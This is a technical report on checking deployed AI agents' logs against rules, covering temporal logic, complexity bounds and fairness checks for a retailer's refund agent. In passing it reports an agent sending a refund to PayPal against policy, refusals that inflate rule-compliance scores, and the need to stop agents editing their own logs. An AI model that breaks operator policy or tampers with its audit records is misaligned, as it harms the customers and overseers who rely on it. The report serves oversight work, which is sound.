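# Auditing the logs of deployed AI systems against stated constraints: what can be checked, at what cost, and how it is done

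## What is recorded, what is checked, and what a check costs

Companies now let AI systems answer customers, pay refunds and edit files, and most of these systems record their actions as they happen. Auditing the logs means comparing these records afterwards with rules stated in advance, such as "no refund above $500 without prior approval". A short program can check that rule against millions of records in minutes. Other rules sound no more complicated, but checking them fully would take years of computing or require a reader who understands what the system told the customer.

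In this report, a log is the stored records of one deployed AI system, in chronological order. Each entry is an event, such as a message, a tool call or a decision. The events from one task or conversation make up a run, which researchers also call a "trace", "trajectory" or "transcript". A constraint is a stated rule that the records must satisfy, and a violation is a record or group of records that breaks it.

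### What a log contains

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, uses "log" for any record that an AI system generates in use. This covers the user's messages, the operator's instructions, the model's replies and sometimes its written reasoning, whatever outside software returned, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes.

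The tool call is usually the auditor's best evidence. It is a request from the model for other software to do something, such as look up an order or pay out money, and it has a fixed format. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a framework for checking agents' tool use against rules, reduces each call to four items: the tool's name, the arguments, the result, and the position in the run. A refund might appear as "issue_refund; invoice 48213, $740; paid; event 14". Checking that refund against a $500 limit takes arithmetic and no judgement. Many logging tools also link events. *A²E* (2026), an auditing engine for agents, stores each operation with a start time, an end time, a status and a pointer to the operation that led to it, so an auditor can trace a payment back to the model call behind it.

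Whether the $740 is in the log at all depends on settings. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for records of running software, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend recording the name of each tool but leave its arguments and result as opt-in fields. They also advise against capturing prompts and replies by default, because the text is bulky and often private. An operator who never touched the defaults could end up with a log in which the agent called a refund tool at 14:02, for an unknown amount. (The conventions are still a draft, and OpenTelemetry has moved the fields to a separate repository, so the details may change.)

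Approvals are harder to find in logs than amounts. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems generally keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions it acted under. They say this is because software can record operational facts automatically from the running system, but somebody has to deliberately attach a permission to an action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists approval status among the fields a useful log needs, and describes the links from an action back to its origins as the most expensive part to record and query at scale.

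Reasoning may be the item that logs record least consistently. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) compared the log formats of six vendors and found that missing reasoning was the only gap that did not depend on the vendor. This evidence is weak because a single annotator examined one worked example per format and no production logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected.

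All of this depends on the agent being unable to edit its own log. To prevent such edits, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, keep events in isolated storage where the agent can add entries but cannot read or change old ones.

### Audits, monitors and tests

Before release, developers test a system on cases they choose. Once it is live, a monitor can watch it act and perhaps stop it. An audit later examines what the system did to real customers.

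*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines precisely how monitors relate to audits. A monitor is a program that takes the events so far and returns a verdict, such as "satisfied", "violated" or "not violated or satisfied yet". A log auditor returns a series of verdicts, one after each event in the log. Any monitor can therefore serve as an auditor if it is fed the stored events in their original order.

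Some rules can only be checked after the fact. A rule that something must eventually happen can't be called broken while the run is still going, so Elkoussy and Perez leave such rules out of their live checks and score them on finished runs. Checking a rule about equal treatment may require comparing a refusal with a payment the agent makes three weeks later. By the time a check like this finds a violation, the money has already been paid.

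### A refund agent with four constraints

Take a retailer whose AI agent handles refund requests. Its log holds 10 million runs of about 20 events each, or 200 million events. In a typical run the customer complains, the agent looks up the order and asks for a photograph, perhaps a supervisor approves, and the agent pays or refuses. The retailer has four constraints:

- A: The agent pays no refund above $500 unless a human approved it earlier in the same run.
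- B: The agent never refunds the same invoice twice, across all runs.
- C: The agent never refuses one customer while paying another whose claim is equal or weaker.
- D: The agent never makes a promise that company policy forbids.

An auditor can check A by looking at one run at a time. Alamdari and colleagues give almost the same rule as an example from finance, with a limit of $10,000. B concerns two payments that may be made months apart. To check C, the auditor has to compare how two customers were treated, though neither run looks wrong by itself. D concerns the meaning of sentences.

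### Constraint A as a formula

The phrase "earlier approval" is ambiguous in English, but a constraint must have one meaning for a program to check it. Many of the exact checkers use linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs.

LTL starts from propositions, which are true or false at each event. Constraint A needs two:

- r: this event is a refund above $500
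- a: this event is a human approval

The usual connectives join them: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (implies). Four more operators refer to time. ○p means that p holds at the next event, □p that p holds from here on without exception, and ◇p that p holds now or at some later event. p U q, "p until q", means that q does happen at some point and that p holds at every event before it. Constraint A is then

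(¬r U a) ∨ □¬r

The formula means "there is no large refund until there is an approval, or there is no large refund at all." The second half, □¬r, is needed because "until" requires the approval to arrive. Without □¬r, the formula would be false for every run in which the agent paid $30 and got no approval because none was needed.

Suppose a supervisor approves at event 11 and the agent pays $740 at event 14. The verdict is open through event 10 and permanently becomes "satisfied" at event 11. Without the approval, the verdict becomes "violated" at event 14, and no later approval can change that. In a run with neither event, the verdict is still open when the run ends at event 20, so the auditor counts the run as compliant.

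There is a loophole. One approval at event 11 also covers a $900 refund at event 16, and another at event 18. If the retailer wants a new approval after each large refund, write φ for the formula above and check

φ ∧ □(r → ○φ)

In words, φ holds from the start, and after every large refund it holds again from the next event. Both formulas are reasonable translations of the English sentence. The retailer has to choose between them, and the choice determines which runs count as violations.

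The check also needs truth values for r and a. For r, a program reads the amount from the tool call. For a, the log may have an approval field. If it has only a chat message in which a supervisor writes "fine, go ahead", a labeller (often a language model) has to turn the text into true or false.

B does not fit into plain LTL, which has no way to refer to "the same invoice" when invoice numbers are unlimited. It needs a variable:

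∀x □(refund(x) → ○□¬refund(x))

The constraint now covers the whole log rather than a single run: for every invoice x, once the agent refunds x, no later event may be a refund of x. Elkoussy and Perez use an extension of this kind, which allows rules of the form "for every x", and check it by substituting each value that appears in the run in turn. That works well for a run that touches a dozen files. But checking each of 5 million refunded invoices against 200 million events would take 10¹⁵ steps. A program can check the same constraint in one pass if it keeps a list of the invoices already refunded and looks up each new refund in it.

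### Three sources of cost

The example separates three costs that have little to do with each other.

The work a check takes depends partly on the number of records. A full check of a log with 200 million events has to read each event at least once, and the amount of reading doubles when the log doubles.

The work a check takes also depends on how many records the auditor must compare at once. A can be checked one run at a time, and B doesn't require comparing runs with each other because the invoice number works as an index. C has no such index. Claims differ in amount, evidence and time since purchase, so it may be that neither of two claims is weaker than the other. The auditor therefore can't just compare the strongest refused claim with the weakest paid one, as would be possible if strength were a single number. The straightforward method is to compare every run with every other, which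 for 10 million runs means 10,000,000 × 9,999,999 / 2, or about 5 × 10¹³ pairs.

The third cost is interpretation. Checking D takes only one pass and no comparisons between customers, but each step of that pass requires reading and interpretation. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model review every action of an agent, the reviews used an average of 47,800 tokens (word fragments) per run. Their runs were simulated office tasks, so the figure is only a rough guide here, but at that rate 10 million runs would take 478 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, checking one constraint would cost $478,000.

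### Growth rates and complexity classes

Computer scientists describe running time by how fast it grows with the size of the input. The table is based on an assumed speed of a million steps per second.

| Method | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 200 million events | 2 × 10⁸ | 3 minutes |
| Sorting the events | about 5.5 × 10⁹ | 1.5 hours |
| Every pair of 10 million runs | 5 × 10¹³ | 1.6 years |
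| Every group of three runs | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 5 million years |
| Every possible subset of just 100 runs | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

A thousand such machines bring the pairs down to about 14 hours. They do nothing useful for the last two rows.

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. This is the usual first test of feasibility, but the table shows that a method can pass it and still be too slow for a large log, since every row except the last is polynomial.

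For some problems, nobody knows a polynomial method. Suppose the retailer's fraud team has a table of which accounts are linked to each other, and wants to know whether it contains a ring of k accounts that are all linked to one another. A suspected ring is quick to verify, since 50 accounts make only 1,225 pairs, but the problem of finding one is NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer is easy to verify, and that a polynomial method for finding answers would also solve every other problem whose answers are easy to verify. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists. PSPACE-complete problems, such as deciding whether any sequence of events could satisfy a given LTL formula, are at least as hard. A computer can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, but as far as anyone knows the time may grow exponentially. An auditor with a recorded run has a much smaller problem,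 because they only need to check whether that one sequence satisfies the formula.

Both labels describe the worst case, and actual logs are often easier to check. The labels also depend on which parts of the problem can grow. If the fraud team only looks for rings of three, the number of groups to check grows with the cube of the number of accounts, which is polynomial. This is the data complexity, which is measured with the constraint fixed while the log grows. If the ring size can grow too, the problem is NP-complete, and this is the combined complexity. A retailer with four short rules and a log that gets longer every day should mostly care about data complexity. Combined complexity starts to matter when the rules are long or generated by a program.

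### Error rates and the base rate

An exact check of A or B makes no mistakes on a complete log. If a language model or a keyword filter checks the log instead, some verdicts will be wrong, and two rates measure how often. The true-positive rate is the share of violating runs that the checker flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of compliant runs that it flags.

Neither number gives the share of flags that are real, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all runs that are violations. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that try to predict harmful behaviour, uses the standard formula, which with b for the base rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate is

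share of flags that are real = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

Suppose that one run in 1,000 breaks constraint D, so the log contains 10,000 violations, and that the checker has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 9,000 of the violations and 99,900 compliant runs, so about 8% of its flags are correct. If one run in ten were a violation, 91% of the same checker's flags would be correct. Violations are usually at least that common in test sets. Zhang and colleagues' test set, for example, had 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones. For 90% of flags to be correct when one run in 1,000 is a violation, the retailer would need a false-positive rate of one in 10,000.

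It also matters whether a false-flag rate is measured per event or per run. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of compliant events, and these errors are independent, about 18% of compliant 20-event runs will have at least one false flag.

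## Complexity results for checking a single run

Before launching its refund agent, the retailer could try to prove that the agent will never break constraint A. The standard method is model checking. A program takes a description of every state a system can be in and every step it can take, and decides whether all possible runs satisfy a formula. A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that this problem is PSPACE-complete for full LTL. The description is often a bigger obstacle than the formula, because just 30 independent yes-or-no settings give about a billion states. Nobody has such a description for an agent built on a language model.

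An auditor's job is easier because the runs have already happened. Checking recorded runs is called path checking, and Feng, Lohrey and Quaas (2014) note in *Path Checking for MTL and TPTL over Data Words* that it may be the only practical option when the source code is unavailable or model checking is infeasible.

Checking a recorded run takes less computation than checking a branching system because every event in the run has exactly one future. Each subformula (a part of the formula that is itself a formula) is therefore either true or false at each event. A run of n events and a formula with m subformulas give n × m truth values, and a program that works them out in the right order needs only a constant number of steps for each. In a branching system, one state can have many futures, and a formula may hold in some and fail in others. The checker has to track which subformulas can be true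 together, and the number of combinations can double with each additional subformula.

### Filling a table from the last event to the first

For LTL, the right order is backwards, since "until" at event 3 depends on what happens later. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner (2012), in *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic with Past and Bounds*, describe this method and give the equations behind it, which they call expansion laws. The law for "until" is

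p U q = q ∨ (p ∧ ○(p U q))

"p until q" (p U q) holds now if q holds now, or if p holds now and p U q holds at the next event. Similarly, "always p" (□p) holds now if p holds now and □p holds at the next event. The last event has no next event, so p U q has the same value as q there, and □p has the same value as p.

Consider a six-event run in which the agent pays too early. The customer complains (event 1), the agent looks up the order (2) and asks for a photograph (3), the agent pays $740 (4), a supervisor approves (5), and the agent says goodbye (6). The program fills in this table for constraint A, column by column from right to left:

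| Subformula | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r (refund above $500) | F | F | F | T | F | F |
| a (human approval) | F | F | F | F | T | F |
| ¬r | T | T | T | F | T | T |
| ¬r U a | F | F | F | F | T | F |
| □¬r | F | F | F | F | T | T |
| (¬r U a) ∨ □¬r | F | F | F | F | T | T |

At event 6 there is no approval, so ¬r U a is false, and no refund, so □¬r is true. The approval at event 5 makes ¬r U a true there. At event 4 the agent issues a refund without an approval, so both formulas become false. They stay false at events 3, 2 and 1 because the value at each of those events is the same as at the next. The bottom-left cell, which gives the verdict for the run, is therefore false, and the run violates the constraint. If events 4 and 5 were swapped, ¬r U a would be true at event 4 and at every event before it, and the run would be compliant.

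The table has 36 cells. For the retailer's whole log it would have 200 million × 6 = 1.2 billion cells, which would take 20 minutes to fill at a million steps per second. The program needs only the current column and the one to its right, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the run.

A program that follows the definitions of the operators literally can be much slower. To evaluate □(p → ◇q), it goes to each event where p holds and scans the rest of the run for q, which can take about n²/2 steps. Another level of nesting can multiply this by n. The recursive procedure that Elkoussy and Perez give for AgentLTL works this way, although an implementation could avoid the repetition by storing earlier results. The slowdown hardly matters for their benchmark, where the reference solutions need at most 50 tool calls. But on a run of a million events, the literal method could take about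 six days and the table about five seconds.

Kuhtz and Finkbeiner distinguish a strong "next", which is false at the last event of a run, from a weak "next", which is true there. The stricter version of constraint A, φ ∧ □(r → ○φ), needs the weak one. With the strong one, every run that ends with a large refund would count as a violation, even if a supervisor approved that refund. AgentLTL has only the strong version, so its users would have to write ¬○¬φ instead of ○φ.

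Many audit rules are easier to write with operators that refer to the past. If ◆a means that a holds now or held at some earlier event, constraint A becomes

□(r → ◆a)

Kuhtz and Finkbeiner use almost the same rule, "b is always preceded by a", as an example of a property that LTL without past operators can express only unintuitively. Other past-time rules are exponentially longer when written with future operators alone. Past operators do not make the check slower, because the program fills in the row for ◆a from the first event to the last, then the rows that depend on it. The retailer should therefore write "earlier approval" rules with past operators, which also makes them easier for a manager to read and correct.

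### Splitting the work between machines

The table seems to require a program to go through a run one event at a time. Whether it does was an open question for some years, until Kuhtz and Finkbeiner settled it. They were partly interested in hardware, where chip designers already use temporal formulas as built-in checks and many parts of a circuit can work at once.

Their method first rewrites the formula so that "not" applies only to propositions, then turns the table into a circuit of and-gates and or-gates. For a single temporal operator, this circuit can be drawn without crossing wires, and fast parallel methods for such circuits already existed. A nested formula like ((a U b) U (c U d)) U e gives a circuit with unavoidable crossings, but that circuit is a tree of smaller circuits without crossings. Once the algorithm has evaluated one input of an operator, it can merge that operator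 with its neighbours in the tree. It does this in many places at the same time, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the formula's size.

This puts LTL path checking in the class NC, which contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input size. The result also covers past operators and limits counted in events, such as "within the next 10 events".

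Bundala and Ouaknine (2014), in *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking*, extended the result to metric temporal logic (MTL), in which operators carry time limits measured on the timestamps. Suppose the retailer decides that an approval expires after 72 hours:

□(r → ◆[0, 72h] a)

Rules like this have the same parallel complexity bound as LTL. On one machine, a program can check this rule in a single pass through the run by storing the time of the latest approval. Bundala and Ouaknine also found a simpler and faster parallel method for formulas that use "next", "eventually", "always" and their past versions but not "until". The past-time version of constraint A without the 72-hour limit is one such formula.

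They also showed that the parallel result no longer holds if formulas may contain exclusive or (one of the two is true, but not both), because path checking becomes P-complete. A P-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time, but a fast parallel method for it would give one for every polynomial-time problem, which most researchers do not expect. With exclusive or, changing a subformula from false to true can change the whole formula from true to false, which the other connectives never allow once "not" applies only to propositions. An auditor can replace exclusive or with (p ∧ ¬q) ∨ (¬p ∧ q), but this writes p and q twice each, so ten nested uses could create about a thousand copies of the innermost part.

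These results matter less for a retailer with many machines, because its 10 million runs are independent and can be checked in parallel. A thousand machines can check 10,000 runs each against constraint A in about a second. This works equally well for formulas with exclusive or.

The results are about splitting up one very long run, such as a single agent session that lasts for months. Even then, a simpler method works if the formula is short. Each machine gets one block of the run. To fill in its part of the table, it needs only that block and the values of the temporal subformulas at the first event of the next block. Constraint A as originally written has two temporal subformulas, ¬r U a and □¬r, so there are four possible combinations of values. Each machine computes its block for all four, and a final program links the results, starting from the last block. For a single run of 200 million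 events split across a thousand machines, each machine works for about five seconds.

Exclusive or causes no trouble here either, because the P-completeness result applies only when formulas can grow. But the number of possibilities doubles with each temporal subformula, so with 20 of them every machine would have to compute about a million versions of its block. The NC result therefore adds something to the simple method only for long formulas, which are probably written by other programs.

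### Rules that compare amounts

An LTL formula cannot refer to the exact amount of a $740 refund once a program has labelled it "above $500". Feng and colleagues study runs in which each event also carries a number, and rules that compare the numbers at different events.

One way to write such rules is MTL, with intervals that now refer to differences between these numbers. Suppose the agent quotes refund amounts to customers, and the retailer doesn't want any quote to be more than $50 below an earlier one in the same run. With q for "this event is a quote", the rule is

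□(q → □[< −50] ¬q)

In words, after a quote, no later quote may have a number more than 50 lower. This constraint has the same form as a time limit, except that amounts can fall as well as rise, while timestamps only increase. Feng and colleagues prove that path checking for MTL becomes P-complete when the numbers can fall. In their proof, the numbers in a run represent the wiring of a circuit, and the formula encodes the wires as links between events whose numbers differ by the right amount. The retailer's check still takes polynomial time, and its 10 million runs can still be checked independently, so the result makes very little practical difference to it.

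Feng and colleagues also consider timed propositional temporal logic (TPTL), which has registers. A register stores the number at one event so that the formula can compare it with numbers at later events. To forbid a second refund of the same invoice within one run, the retailer can store the invoice number in a register x at each refund:

□(refund → x.○□(refund → invoice ≠ x))

Here "x." means "store the current invoice number in x", and ○ is the weak "next". With one register, a program can fill in one table for each of the n values the register might hold, which takes about n² × m steps. With k registers, it needs a table for each of up to nᵏ combinations of values, so the work is polynomial if k is fixed.

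If the number of registers can grow, the problem is PSPACE-complete. In their proof, Feng and colleagues start with a logical puzzle of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ …", where each variable is true or false. They turn it into a formula with one register per variable, plus one extra, and a run whose numbers count 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each register stores one of two neighbouring numbers, which stand for true and false. "Always" expresses "for every", and "eventually" expresses "there is". A puzzle with 50 variables needs a run of only 102 events, but trying all the combinations could take 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, attempts. The difficulty comes entirely from the formula. Rules for refunds will probably never need more than two or three registers.

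The complexity of checking an endless run also depends on whether the numbers are written in binary or unary (where 5 is five strokes). The notation makes no difference for finished runs, so an auditor can ignore it.

Model checking becomes even harder relative to path checking once numbers are involved. Feng and colleagues list earlier proofs that model checking is undecidable for both MTL and TPTL when the system is a one-counter machine, a finite program with a single counter, so no algorithm can give the correct answer in every case. The retailer can check its quote rule on every recorded run in polynomial time, but no general method exists for proving such a rule in advance, even for a system far simpler than its agent.

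### Rules with several variables

Some rules connect more than two events. Suppose the retailer can revoke a supervisor's authority, and requires every large refund to follow an approval by a supervisor whose authority was not revoked between the approval and the refund. In first-order logic, where variables can stand for events, the rule is: for every large refund x, there is an earlier approval y such that no revocation z of the approving supervisor's authority occurs between y and x.

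The straightforward program has three nested loops. It goes through every event as a candidate for x, then for each x every candidate for y, and for each pair every candidate for z. With v variables it may have to try nᵛ combinations:

| Variables | Run of 20 events | Run of 10,000 events | Log of 200 million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 400 | 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 3 | 8,000 | 10¹² | 8 × 10²⁴ |

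Checking even three variables takes little time for a typical refund run. For a run of 10,000 events, it would take 12 days at a million combinations per second.

Moshe Vardi introduced the distinction between data complexity and combined complexity in his 1982 work on database queries. He showed that evaluating a fixed first-order query takes only logarithmic memory in the size of the database, which implies polynomial time, but that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the query can grow too. An auditor's rules are fixed, so the fixed-query bound applies. But polynomial time includes n³, which can still be impractical for a long run, as the table shows.

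Nested loops take about nᵛ steps, but another method may check the same rule faster. For the rule about supervisors, a program can go through the run once and keep a list of the supervisors whose approvals are still valid. An approval adds a supervisor to the list, a revocation removes them, and a large refund is a violation if the list is empty. This takes roughly n steps instead of n³. However, somebody has to find a shortcut for each rule and make sure it is equivalent to the original, whereas nested loops work for any first-order rule.

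Splitting a rule into separate conditions also makes checking faster, because the number of steps depends on how many variables a program must hold at the same time, not how many the rulebook contains. Checking five conditions with two variables each takes about 5 × n² steps, while combining them into one search over ten variables could take about n¹⁰.

### AgentLTL: variables that range over lists

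Designers of rule languages for AI agents must decide how freely rules can use variables. In AgentLTL, Elkoussy and Perez let variables range only over finite lists. Before the checker evaluates a rule, a function called an extractor collects the relevant items from the run, such as the names of all files the agent opened. The checker then substitutes each item in turn, so two nested variables over lists of 12 items each produce 144 copies of the rule, which is manageable for short runs.

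The verdict therefore depends on the extractor. If it returns an empty list, a rule that starts with "for every" is automatically true. Elkoussy and Perez encountered this when they tested a rule that every name or number in an agent's answer must appear in the output of some tool. They asked models to locate particular functions in Python code and, in one condition, told them to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse. With this instruction, the share of Gemma-4-31B's runs that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but only 3.4% of runs both satisfied the rule and gave a correct answer. Most of the improvement for the larger models came from refusals, which satisfied the rule because they contained nothing to check.

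The same thing could happen to the retailer without anyone noticing. If a software update renames the invoice field and the extractor stops finding refunds, the rule "every refund has an approval" will hold in all 10 million runs. A simple precaution is to report, next to each verdict, how many items the rule applied to.

AgentLTL's basic conditions are also limited in how they express order. According to the definitions, Called(search) is true at every event if the agent calls the search tool anywhere in the run. Taken literally, this makes □(Called(search) → ◇Called(cite)) true for a run in which the agent cites first and searches afterwards, even though the formula appears to require a citation after each search. Users who want to check the order have to use conditions like Before(approve, refund), which compares only the first call of each tool and is false if either call is missing.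 On its own, this condition would make every run without a refund a violation. For constraint A, it is safer to write r and a as custom conditions, which AgentLTL allows and which can depend on the position in the run. The rule is then ¬r W a, where W ("weak until") is AgentLTL's short form for the two halves of the original formula.

Judging by Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark, checking the order of calls is worth the effort. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the full sequence of tool calls. All seven models they tested did worst on this kind of check. These numbers may not apply to real agents, because the tasks were artificial arithmetic procedures and the prescribed order came from a single reference run. In some of the failures, the model seems to have grouped calls that it should have made one by one, which may be harmless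 in practice.

AgentLTL records the position of each call but no clock time, so a 72-hour limit would need a custom condition and timestamps from another source. Elkoussy and Perez also say that the language cannot express hyperproperties, which are rules that compare several runs, so it cannot express constraint C.

### Agent-C: a solver and the state of the tools

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, take a different approach with Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call before the agent makes it. Its rules use five patterns: Before, After, Seq (one call follows another), Forall and Exists. If approvals are tool calls, constraint A could look like this:

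Before(refund(invoice = i, amount = x), x > 500, approve(invoice = j), i == j)

This requires at least one approval for the same invoice before any refund above $500. It is stricter than the LTL version because an approval for one invoice no longer covers refunds for others, but the agent can still refund the same invoice several times after one approval.

Agent-C translates the rules and the run so far into first-order logic. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to check whether the proposed call is compatible with the rules. Agent-C runs the solver again when the agent tries to end the conversation, which catches "After" rules that the agent has not yet fulfilled, such as closing every file it opened. Each proposed tool call requires at least one solver call, although Agent-C reduces the work by reusing earlier results. An auditor of finished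 runs doesn't need a solver for this, because the log contains all the values and a program can evaluate the formula directly.

More importantly, Agent-C's rules, unlike AgentLTL's, can refer to the state of the tools, such as who owns an order. In an example Kamath and colleagues take from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions but still tried to send the money to PayPal. The conversation may not contain the original payment method, so Agent-C looks it up in the order data.

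With Agent-C, all the agents tested complied with the policies 100% of the time, compared with 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5 without it. A system that blocks every call that breaks its rules should reach 100% on those rules, so this result mainly confirms that the implementation works. It doesn't show that the rules match the policy. In the refund example, the formal rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so a refund to a stranger's gift card would pass unless another rule or the payment software blocked it.

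Database lookups also make some rules that span runs much easier to check. Constraint B can be checked one call at a time if the retailer's database shows whether an invoice has already been refunded. The check needs the database's state just before the call, which Agent-C reads and stores with the event. An auditor who queries the database months later will find every invoice the agent has ever refunded marked as refunded, including those it refunded only once. To make such rules checkable afterwards, the retailer needs to log what the database returned at the time of the call.

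## Complexity results for constraints that span many runs

For rules that relate records from different runs, such as constraints B and C, the amount of computation depends mainly on what the auditor is looking for. Pairs of records that agree exactly are easy to find, much easier than pairs in which one record is better than the other. Some rules require a single explanation that fits all the records, and for several of these nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

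### Exact matches

A program can store the refunded invoices for constraint B in a hash table, where it calculates each invoice's place from its number. A lookup then takes about as long with 5 million invoices as with 500. Sorting also works, because it puts refunds of the same invoice next to each other. Sorting 5 million refunds takes about 10⁸ steps, or two minutes at a million steps per second. To use several machines, the retailer can assign refunds to them by the last digits of the invoice number, so that refunds of the same invoice always go to the same machine.

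A table of many billions of invoices may not fit in memory. *Database Theory in Action* (Koutris, Vansummeren and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact substitute, the Bloom filter. For each refund, hash functions map the invoice number to a few positions in a long row of bits, and the program turns those bits on. If all the bits for a new refund are already on, the agent may have refunded that invoice before. The filter sometimes gives a false alarm but never misses a repeat, so a program can collect suspicious invoice numbers in one pass through the log and check them exactly in a second.

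The same method can check part of constraint C. To find customers who received different decisions on identical claims, a program groups the claims by their attributes and looks for groups that contain both a payment and a refusal. However, this misses a refused customer whose claim was slightly better than one the agent paid.

### Stronger and weaker claims

Suppose a labeller has reduced each claim to d yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the item arrived damaged, whether there is a photograph, and whether the customer has a receipt. Every "yes" counts in the customer's favour. One claim is equal to or weaker than another if each of its yeses is also a yes in the other. The agent has therefore violated constraint C if it paid one claim and refused another that has every yes that the paid claim has.

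Ryan Williams studied almost exactly this problem in *A new algorithm for optimal constraint satisfaction and its implications* (2004). Given two lists of sets, the task is to find a set in the first list that is contained in a set in the second. Williams points out that this is equivalent to the orthogonal vectors problem. Two rows of zeros and ones are orthogonal if no position has a 1 in both. For example, if a paid claim is 10100 and a refused claim is 11100, swapping the zeros and ones in the refused claim gives 00011, which marks the attributes it lacks. The paid claim has none of these attributes, so 10100 and 00011 are orthogonal, and the paid claim is equal to or weaker than the refused one.

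Williams showed that a method much faster than comparing every pair would also give a faster way to solve satisfiability (SAT). SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that make every clause of a logical formula true, where a clause is a condition such as "x or not y". Trying every choice of values takes about 2ⁿ steps.

The proof turns the formula into two lists of claims. It splits the variables into two halves and lists all 2^(n/2) choices of values for each half. Each choice for the first half becomes a "paid claim" whose attributes are the clauses it fails to satisfy. Each choice for the second half becomes a "refused claim" whose attributes are the clauses it satisfies. If a refused claim has every attribute of a paid claim, its choice of values satisfies every clause that the paid claim's choice leaves open, so the two choices together make the formula true.

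In the formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y), with clauses numbered 1 to 3, setting x to true leaves only clause 2 unsatisfied, and setting it to false leaves 1 and 3. Setting y to true satisfies 1 and 2, and setting it to false satisfies 3. The only set left by x that is contained in a set satisfied by y is {2}, which is in {1, 2}, so the formula is true exactly when x and y are both true.

Each list has N = 2^(n/2) entries, so comparing all pairs takes N² = 2ⁿ steps, which is no better than trying every choice. A method that took N^1.5 steps would solve SAT in 2^(0.75n) steps. For 60 variables, that is about 3.5 × 10¹³ steps instead of about 10¹⁸. In general, a method that took N^(2−ε) steps would solve SAT in about 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps.

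The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) rules out such an improvement. *Algorithms and Hardness for Linear Algebra on Geometric Graphs* (2020) defines SETH as the hypothesis that for every ε > 0 there is a clause length for which no algorithm, even a randomized one, solves SAT with n variables in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If SETH is true and the number of attributes is well above the logarithm of N, every method for finding a pair that violates C takes close to N² steps in the worst case.

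SETH is unproven and stronger than the common belief that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. *Superlinear Lower Bounds Based on ETH* (2020) notes that the quadratic barrier is not known to follow even from the weaker exponential time hypothesis, which says that SAT with three literals per clause takes 2^(εn) steps for some ε > 0. Researchers still build on the barrier. *Fine-Grained Classification Of Detecting Dominating Patterns* (2025), for example, assumes a generalized version of it.

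Comparing all pairs of runs at a billion comparisons a second takes about 14 hours for 10 million runs and about 16 years for a billion runs. Skipping pairs with the same decision removes at least half of the comparisons, but the work still grows with the square of the number of runs.

These times are for comparisons that each take a single step on short rows of bits. If a language model had to read about 1,000 tokens to compare each pair, comparing all pairs among 10 million runs would take 5 × 10¹⁶ tokens and cost $50 billion at $1 per million tokens. The retailer should therefore have the labeller read each run once and use an ordinary program to compare the labels.

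With few attributes, the check can be done in less than quadratic time. *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture for Branching Programs and Formulas* (2017) mentions well-known methods that take roughly N + 2^d steps. One makes a table of all 2^d possible claims and marks those the agent has paid. It then goes through the attributes one at a time, and for each marked claim without the attribute, it also marks the same claim with the attribute added. At the end, a claim is marked if the agent has paid an equal or weaker one, so the program only has to look up each refused claim. With 20 attributes, filling in the table takes about 20 million steps. With 40, it takes about 4.4 × 10¹³, almost as many as comparing all pairs of 10 million runs.

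Even with 40 attributes, actual claims probably repeat often. If 10 million claims have only 20,000 different combinations of attributes, there are about 200 million pairs of combinations, which a program can compare in a fraction of a second. The program should therefore merge identical claims before comparing any.

Sorting is enough to find violations if the strength of a claim depends on two numbers. The program sorts the claims by the first number, from weakest to strongest, then goes through them in order and stores the lowest second number among the paid claims so far. A refused claim is a violation if its second number is equal to or higher than the stored one.

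### Patterns that join many records

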